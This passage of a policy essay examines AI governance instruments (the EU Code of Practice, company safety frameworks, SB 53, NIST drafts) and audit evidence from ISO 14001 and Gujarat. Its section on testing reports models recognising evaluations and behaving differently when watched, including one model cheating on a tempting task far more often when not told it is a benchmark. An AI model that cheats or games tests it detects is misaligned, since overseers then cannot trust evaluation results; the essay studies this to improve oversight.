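Committees can use a method that ecologists developed for counting animals to estimate how many failures they have missed. Two teams search the same draft separately. If one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to notice the same things. Two teams of engineers might produce nearly identical lists and both miss failures a tenant would spot immediately, so the teams should have different backgrounds.

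For the most serious harms, experience can't yet make up for these blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues note that a catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. Testing the model is an imperfect substitute because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Asking a model whether it suspects a test is not a reliable way to find out. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.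 Opus 4.6's predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction.

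A small experiment with a newer Anthropic model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

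Even so, they show how a clause that accepts test results as proof could go wrong. If a standard allowed cheating in up to 10% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would pass with the added line and fail without it. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a test could also fail a model that behaves acceptably in real use. In either case, the score would partly measure what the model believed about the test.

A standard should therefore treat such results as one piece of evidence. It could require providers to build tests from real tasks, repeat them with different descriptions of the tests' purpose, and compare the results with monitored use after launch. If the results differ widely, the provider should not be able to rely on the best one.

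Drafters can also write requirements that an auditor can check without relying on the model's behaviour. To test the hold on irreversible actions, the auditor can replace the agent with a simple script that sends 600 requests an hour, including some unapproved deletions. The script can't recognise a test, and the hold should stop every unapproved deletion.

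## Are faster instruments better for the most capable models?

The standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or public benefits, but not the general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release every few months. Governments and companies have filled the gap with documents that are quicker to produce and tend to be more specific about dangerous capabilities than formal standards are. Their main weakness is that the company a document should restrain often decides what goes into it or who sees the evidence.

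| Instrument | Who wrote it, and how fast | Who can change it | Who checks it | What it requires before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, in just over nine months | The Commission's AI Office organises reviews | The AI Office | A safety framework, tests and a report on the model |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | The company, at its own pace | The company, at any time | The company and any reviewers it invites | Whatever the company has promised, usually tests for a few dangerous capabilities |
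| California's SB 53 | State legislators, in under nine months | State legislators | The state's attorney general | A published framework and a report on the model |
| NIST's "zero drafts" | NIST, with public comments; first outline in about four months | NIST, then the standards body that receives the draft | Nobody | Nothing |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, before a harmonised standard could be ready. The Act therefore lets companies rely on a code of practice to show that they comply "until a harmonised standard is published". Unlike a cited standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

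The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They started on 30 September 2024, published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments from about 1,000 participants. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. If work on a harmonised standard had also started on 30 September 2024 and moved at the average pace, the standard would be ready in late 2027.

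The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The developer must write a safety framework and decide what level of risk it will accept. It must test for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It must send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. Independent evaluators usually have to test the model too, although the developer may skip this if, for example, the model is as safe as one it has already assessed.

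No national body voted on the Code, so objectors could not block a draft as they did with EN 18286. The experts decided which comments to accept. In the third draft, they moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every developer had to assess to those developers could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and the final text partly reversed this change. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always test for. Corporate Europe Observatory also complained that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters.

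Some companies thought the Code still asked too much. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. About two dozen companies had signed by the time the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and show the AI Office how it does so.

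Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The Commission has said it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027.

The quick drafting left some details unsettled. In October 2026, nearly three months after its power to fine began, the European Commission published its report on who at a company should hold which responsibilities for risk. The report interprets this one commitment using its wording, its purpose and the surrounding law, and adds a checklist. Signatories had been trying to meet the commitment without that guidance for more than a year.

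### From a measured capability to a duty

The Code and most company frameworks contain if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain capability, the developer must take certain steps before going further. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one.

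Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a commitment can work from trigger to decision. Anthropic had committed to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon.

In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. According to Anthropic's system card, the first group scored 25% on average and the second 63%, so the model improved scores by a factor of:

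63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a factor of 5 would add significant risk. The model passed on the averages alone, but each score had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true factor could have been as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12).

Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards unless the company could rule out the capability, and Anthropic decided it could not. It released the model with filters that block help with such weapons and with tighter protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

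Doubt did not have the same effect in August 2026. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

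METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

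Nobody can measure the speed-up as precisely as the threshold assumes. METR's main benchmark estimate for October was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If a duty starts at a factor of 2, the central estimate would not trigger it, but the upper end of the interval would. An if-then commitment should specify which figure counts before anyone knows the result.

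### When the company rewrites its own threshold

A developer can change safety commitments that it wrote itself. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the release would trigger. Anthropic no longer had to protect the model's weights against theft by certain employees with access to the systems that handle them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

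Anthropic made a larger change with version 3 of its policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version abandoned the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes further updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

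Amodei has a point about flexibility. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. A company needs to be able to replace such tests. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a change fixes a standard or weakens it when the company makes both kinds of change in the same way, sometimes days before a release it wants to make.

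### What outside reviewers get to see

Documents that can be written quickly can also improve quickly if someone competent criticises them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, tested a new format as practice for possible future obligations, and published the report with an internal review and one by METR. Full risk reports followed in February and August 2026. The three versions appeared within ten months, whereas a new European standard takes more than two years to draft.

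In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected to the use of staff surveys, because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. It added that the argument had overlooked how AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but that report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic already had a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview.

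METR's October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call this risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, which will not stay true for long. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

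The terms of that review limit what it can show. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so a company can evidently let harsh criticism through. But these terms don't protect readers if a company chooses to block it.

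METR had much better access for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Between August and October, it saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers. It could publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean that outside scientists cannot check METR's judgement.

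Someone also has to check that the safeguards keep working. The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological misuse had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed it. A measured capability had triggered the right duty, but the company had not fully carried it out.

### Laws that make a company keep its word

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

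Under SB 53, each company sets its own thresholds, tests and safeguards and describes them in a published framework. The law doesn't require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million.

A law like SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises binding, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older policy. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's view that the new document is weaker and has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

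SB 53 also gives a large developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so the developer can release a model before explaining the change. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic changed its framework eight days before a release. Under SB 53, a company could do the same and explain the change three weeks after the release. Requiring 30 days' notice before the release would give critics time to object while the company could still act on their objections.

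The state laws may not last in their present form. A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz doubts that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

### What formal standards would add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 (general), ISO/IEC 23894 (AI) and ISO 14971 (medical devices). The results were mixed, but if speed made safety documents careless, the slower ISO standards should have been better in most respects.

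| Step | What the company frameworks offer | What they tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Named people or groups, and channels for reporting breaches | Whether those people have enough staff and money |
| Thresholds | Specific capabilities that trigger action | Why the threshold is where it is, and how likely and severe the harm would be |
| Finding risks | A short list of catastrophic risks | A method for finding others |
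| Testing | Quick early tests that trigger deeper ones | How several results combine into one estimate of risk |
| Safeguards | Measures made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | How the company will put them in place |

The standards are stronger on most of the items in the last column, but they are often abstract and rarely provide for quick early tests or outside evaluators. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. A company could follow ISO 31000 carefully without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

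Aviation standards and company frameworks differ most clearly in their risk thresholds. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can use that figure to compare risks across an engine, a wing and a computer. Company frameworks mostly describe bad scenarios in words. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a given level for biological weapons represents the same risk as the same level for automated research, even within one company.

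Measuring risk against a baseline can also hide a problem. OpenAI's framework counts "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that makes an attack 10% more likely than the previous model did. Each can call its own contribution small, but by the fifth release the attack is 61% more likely than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard make developers specify the baseline. They also want developers to link test results to likelihood and severity, and to list in advance what a bad result can lead to, such as stronger safeguards or no release. Meta's framework already included a version of this list, with three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release.

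The comparison covers what companies wrote, which may be less than what they do internally, and several of the frameworks have changed since. Some of its authors work for standards organisations and may be inclined to think that standards help. Still, the Code of Practice supports their view that a quick document can be thorough. Its drafters, who were not selling a model, finished it in nine months, and it requires companies to give the people responsible for risk adequate resources, which most company frameworks left vague.

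### NIST's head start for committees

NIST is trying to combine a quick first draft with a formal process. Under its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, NIST collects public comments, writes a preliminary standard and gives it to a standards body, which then follows its usual procedure. It published an outline on testing and evaluating AI in July 2025 and one on documenting datasets and models in September.

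A committee that starts with a full draft saves some drafting time, but the enquiry and the votes take as long as before. A draft from an agency with no product to sell may also cause less rivalry than one from a competitor, although companies can still fight over every clause.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In January 2026 it asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. Identity matters for the agent that cleans up customer records because it lets the database check which person, if any, authorised a deletion. So far developers can build on this work, but it does not oblige them to do anything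 before release.

### Should these texts become formal standards now?

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued for formal standards when the AI Act was still a proposal. Lawmakers often take safety measures from existing standards, so they may overlook a good practice that nobody has standardised. Writing a standard also forces people to make a loosely described practice precise enough for a new company to adopt. And US competition law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, so rival developers can use it to work together on safety with less legal risk.

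They doubted that existing standards bodies would be fast enough, and suggested designing a new one for the most advanced AI. It would start and update standards very quickly, publish them for free, and estimate how much each one reduces the worst risks. Its standards would not let a company conclude that a system is safe merely because the company had completed a checklist.

A reader commenting on their post objected that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, so they do little to improve what the leaders do. This is a problem for the most capable models, because the leaders are the companies that most need restraining.

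Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to set shared technical standards for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks the world will probably need such standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but people don't yet agree on how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it or how well that works, and the companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence first, so that competitors can copy what works, independent scientists can join the debate, and everyone can see whether the evaluators are any good.

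The 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues on open problems in risk management supports this caution. It finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models. A standard written in early 2026 might have required tests of automated research that had saturated by August, and companies could have kept passing or failing them for years.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants detailed requirements but does not insist on the formal procedure for setting standards. His paper *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* proposes that the US and the EU agree on expert-informed standards and fine companies that violate them. Insurers and large customers could add pressure. The standards need not come from a recognised standards body, because some matters are too hard to pin down and few people read formal standards that cost money. Brundage calls the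 Code of Practice one promising effort, and thinks it may be good for standards to evolve in close contact with daily practice, perhaps through an industry body. To show that companies comply, he would rely on published information, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

Cotra's objection is convincing for tests and numerical thresholds, which should stay for now in documents that experts can rewrite within months. It is weaker for duties that don't depend on unsettled science. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems where researchers disagree from problems where people agree on good practice but companies fail to follow it. A committee could start with the second group. It could require a developer to name who decides whether to release a model, to decide in advance how it will treat an uncertain measurement, and to announce any change to a threshold 30 days before releasing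 a model under the new threshold. An auditor could check all of these from dated records, without knowing how to measure loss of control.

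## Do standards change what companies deploy?

A company can give an auditor a full set of dated records without changing anything about the system it sells. Most AI standards are too new for anyone to know how often this happens, but researchers have had longer to study two older management system standards, ISO 14001 on environmental management and ISO 9001 on quality. Economists have also run a randomised trial of environmental auditors in India, which is directly relevant to AI because AI developers usually pay their own auditors too.

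### Why companies adopt standards

A company may adopt a standard because a law rewards adoption, a customer requires it, a rival is already certified, or the company wants evidence of reasonable care in case it is sued. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how well an operator governs itself, not just whether it meets the legal minimum.

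Reputation also matters. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary standard to a club whose members share a good name that outsiders can't use. A factory that cuts its pollution on its own gets less credit than one with a certificate that customers recognise.

But members benefit from the standard's reputation whether they do the work well or badly, so some will do as little as the auditor allows. The supplier of the city's benefits system could write an oversight procedure the week before an audit and leave the product unchanged. Nemati, Zheng and Hu suggest in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* that heavy polluters may also get certified to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections. Certification might then do little to reduce their pollution, or might even coincide with an increase.

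### Better companies or better standards?

Certified suppliers can look safer than others even if the standard does nothing. Suppose 50 careful suppliers each have two serious incidents a year, and 50 careless ones each have ten. If 40 of the careful suppliers and ten of the careless ones get certified, the certified group averages 3.6 incidents a year, 57% fewer than the uncertified group's 8.4, even though no supplier changed its behaviour.

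Researchers try to remove this bias by comparing companies that were similar before certification. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than the others. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. It is more surprising because the standard has weak monitoring and penalties. Their companion study of about 3,700 facilities found that joining also improved compliance with government regulations.

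However, Nemati and colleagues list at least four studies published between 2005 and 2015 that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Their 2019 paper, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, covers toxic releases from US makers of transport equipment and suggests that encouraging adoption might work for large firms.

How well a facility follows ISO 14001 may explain some of the disagreement. Certified facilities that implemented the standard properly have performed better than uncertified ones, but those that implemented it poorly have not, and certified facilities as a whole showed no significant advantage. If only 30% of certified AI suppliers followed a standard properly and each cut its incidents by 20%, while the rest saw no change, the average reduction across certified suppliers would be 6%. Even the advantage of the facilities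 that implemented ISO 14001 properly may come partly from better management they already had.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

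ISO 9001 is about quality, so it is not very surprising that it did more for sales than for safety. The results are still a reason to doubt that a general management standard will protect people it doesn't specifically mention. Matching also can't rule out every other cause of growth. If an ambitious new director wins more customers and also gets the company certified, the certificate will seem to have caused the growth.

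### The auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by randomly assigning each factory to one of two audit systems. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

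The system's written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

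The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system, and the rest moved to a new one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning |
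| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported 84% of readings as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the repeated readings were. The auditors often reported a figure just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

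The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where they had the new terms. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system had pollution levels 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. The researchers used standard deviations so they could combine pollutants measured in different units. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

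The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's electricity. When they found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% were. An honest report was therefore likely to bring severe penalties only for the worst polluters.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the reduction, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, though the benefit figure depends mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

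The trial also can't show which part of the package worked, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might have started to collude with the colleges checking them if it had gone on longer.

### Who should pay an AI auditor?

AI audits mostly resemble Gujarat's old system, in which companies chose and paid their own auditors. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certification body. Even METR, which criticized Anthropic harshly, did one of its reviews on terms that let the company veto publication. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company under audit hired its auditor directly.

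A regulator could copy the new auditing system by charging AI suppliers a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second team repeat some of the checks. For the benefits system, the second team would arrive unannounced and watch the official try to release a payment. Most auditors could learn to do this, and a second visit would cost much less than certifying a system wrongly.

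The system would be harder to run for the most capable models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only three organisations can test a model for dangerous capabilities, random assignment won't stop them from wanting to stay on good terms with developers they will soon be assigned again. The second team would also need the same access to the same version of the model. Otherwise the developer could blame any difference between the two teams' results on an update.

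Rechecking 20% of auditors' reports may not be enough. If each false report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who files ten has an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰), but one who files two has a 64% chance. With so few developers and models, a regulator should recheck every major safety claim.

Better reports also have to lead to consequences. In Gujarat, plants cut pollution where they expected a penalty. If a regulator received accurate AI audits but did not act on them, companies would probably leave their products unchanged.

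### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

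An employer can also avoid the audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer who says that recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview is not covered, and only the employer knows how recruiters use the score.

Few employers published anything at first. By September 2023, *NYC AI Audit Law* by Fleischer-Black had identified public audit results from just five companies, using searches and tips from lawyers and auditors. In a larger search reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not be using a covered tool.

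This also makes the published results a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 has much more reason than one with 0.95 to decide that its tool isn't covered and not publish the ratio.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible.

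The department had a workbook for these reviews and access to the city's technology office but used neither. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show whether recruiters ever see candidates the software ranked low.

Employers may now have more reason to comply. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a single violation that continues for a year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and predicts more aggressive enforcement under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. But the department enforces many other consumer and labour laws, and the hiring law may not be a priority.

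These reviews of the New York law mostly checked paperwork, and none measured whether candidates had a fairer chance after it took effect. Some employers may have dropped a biased tool without telling anyone, a success that a search of company websites would miss.

Drafters should avoid making a duty depend on something only the company knows. New York could have required all employers that use scoring software to declare that they use it, including those that believe they are exempt. An inspector could then have compared each declaration with the software's records.

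### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tells a buyer

Large AI companies began getting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates within about a year of the standard's publication in December 2023. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Amazon's covered four of its AI services, so buyers should check that a certificate covers the product they want.

A management-system certificate also doesn't guarantee that a company's safeguards work. The auditor checks whether the company has a process for monitoring them, but doesn't usually test the filters by attacking them. A certified company can therefore have a gap like the 11-month one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 in its filters for chemical and biological misuse.

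Counting certificates would show how popular the standard is, but not whether it makes products safer. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified AI suppliers would have the same problem as the early studies of ISO 14001, because careful suppliers are probably more likely to seek certification.

A government that subsidises certification for small firms could get better evidence on whether certification changes what they deploy by awarding the subsidy by lottery. A year later, inspectors who did not know which suppliers had won would visit the suppliers' customers and test whether an official could stop a decision. If 20% of suppliers would normally fail this test and certification halved that rate, the study would need about 200 suppliers in each group, slightly fewer than in Gujarat, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some winners did not get certified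 or some losers did.

### Insurers as enforcers

An insurer has a better reason than a certification body to find out whether a safeguard works, because it pays when the safeguard fails. Suppose an AI agent that cleans up a company's customer records has a 2% chance each year of causing a €5 million claim, an expected cost of €100,000. Requiring approval for irreversible deletions would halve the risk and cost the company €20,000 a year. If the insurer cuts the annual premium by €30,000 in return, the company gains €10,000 and the insurer gains €20,000. But if the company gets the discount and then stops requiring approval, the insurer loses €30,000, so it will want to check that the safeguard is still in place.

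This arrangement works only if the insurer explicitly covers AI losses and prices them. Most of this risk now falls under general policies, and a company with one of those saves nothing on its premium by adopting a standard. Trout and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude AI losses, and those insurers also have no reason to care whether a company adopts the safeguard.

Insurers also need customers who can't easily go elsewhere. If one insurer asks for proof that the hold works and another asks only for a signed form, a careless company will choose the second, much as polluters in Gujarat could shop for a lenient auditor. Common minimum standards, backed by reinsurers, would make this harder.

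Insurance only makes companies address losses that courts or contracts hold them liable for, so insurers do little to enforce standards where liability law is weak. If a tenant loses a home because of the city's benefits system but can't prove who was at fault, the insurer pays nothing and the premium stays the same.

Insurance is difficult to price even when these conditions hold. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. They suggest using performance tests in place of some of the missing claims history, but insurers would then have to deal with models that detect when they are being tested.

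Trout and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. They credit this advice with helping to sharply reduce deaths, while insurance became easier to get. For AI, however, their case is mostly a plan for what insurers could do by 2030. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if the plan succeeds.

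Insurance is least suited to the failures that could do the most damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, can normally expect about ten claims a year. If most of those customers use the same model and it develops a fault, hundreds could claim at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude some such losses for now, including those that start with a fault at the model's supplier. They think the worst risks will need other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers and a government guarantee.

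A 1957 US law limits nuclear operators' liability for an accident to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues propose a similar cap for AI developers who are certified as meeting strict safety standards. The cap would be valuable enough to make most developers apply. But victims would bear any losses above it, and if developers chose and paid their certifiers, they could get the protection with the kind of lenient audit that Gujarat's factories used to buy.
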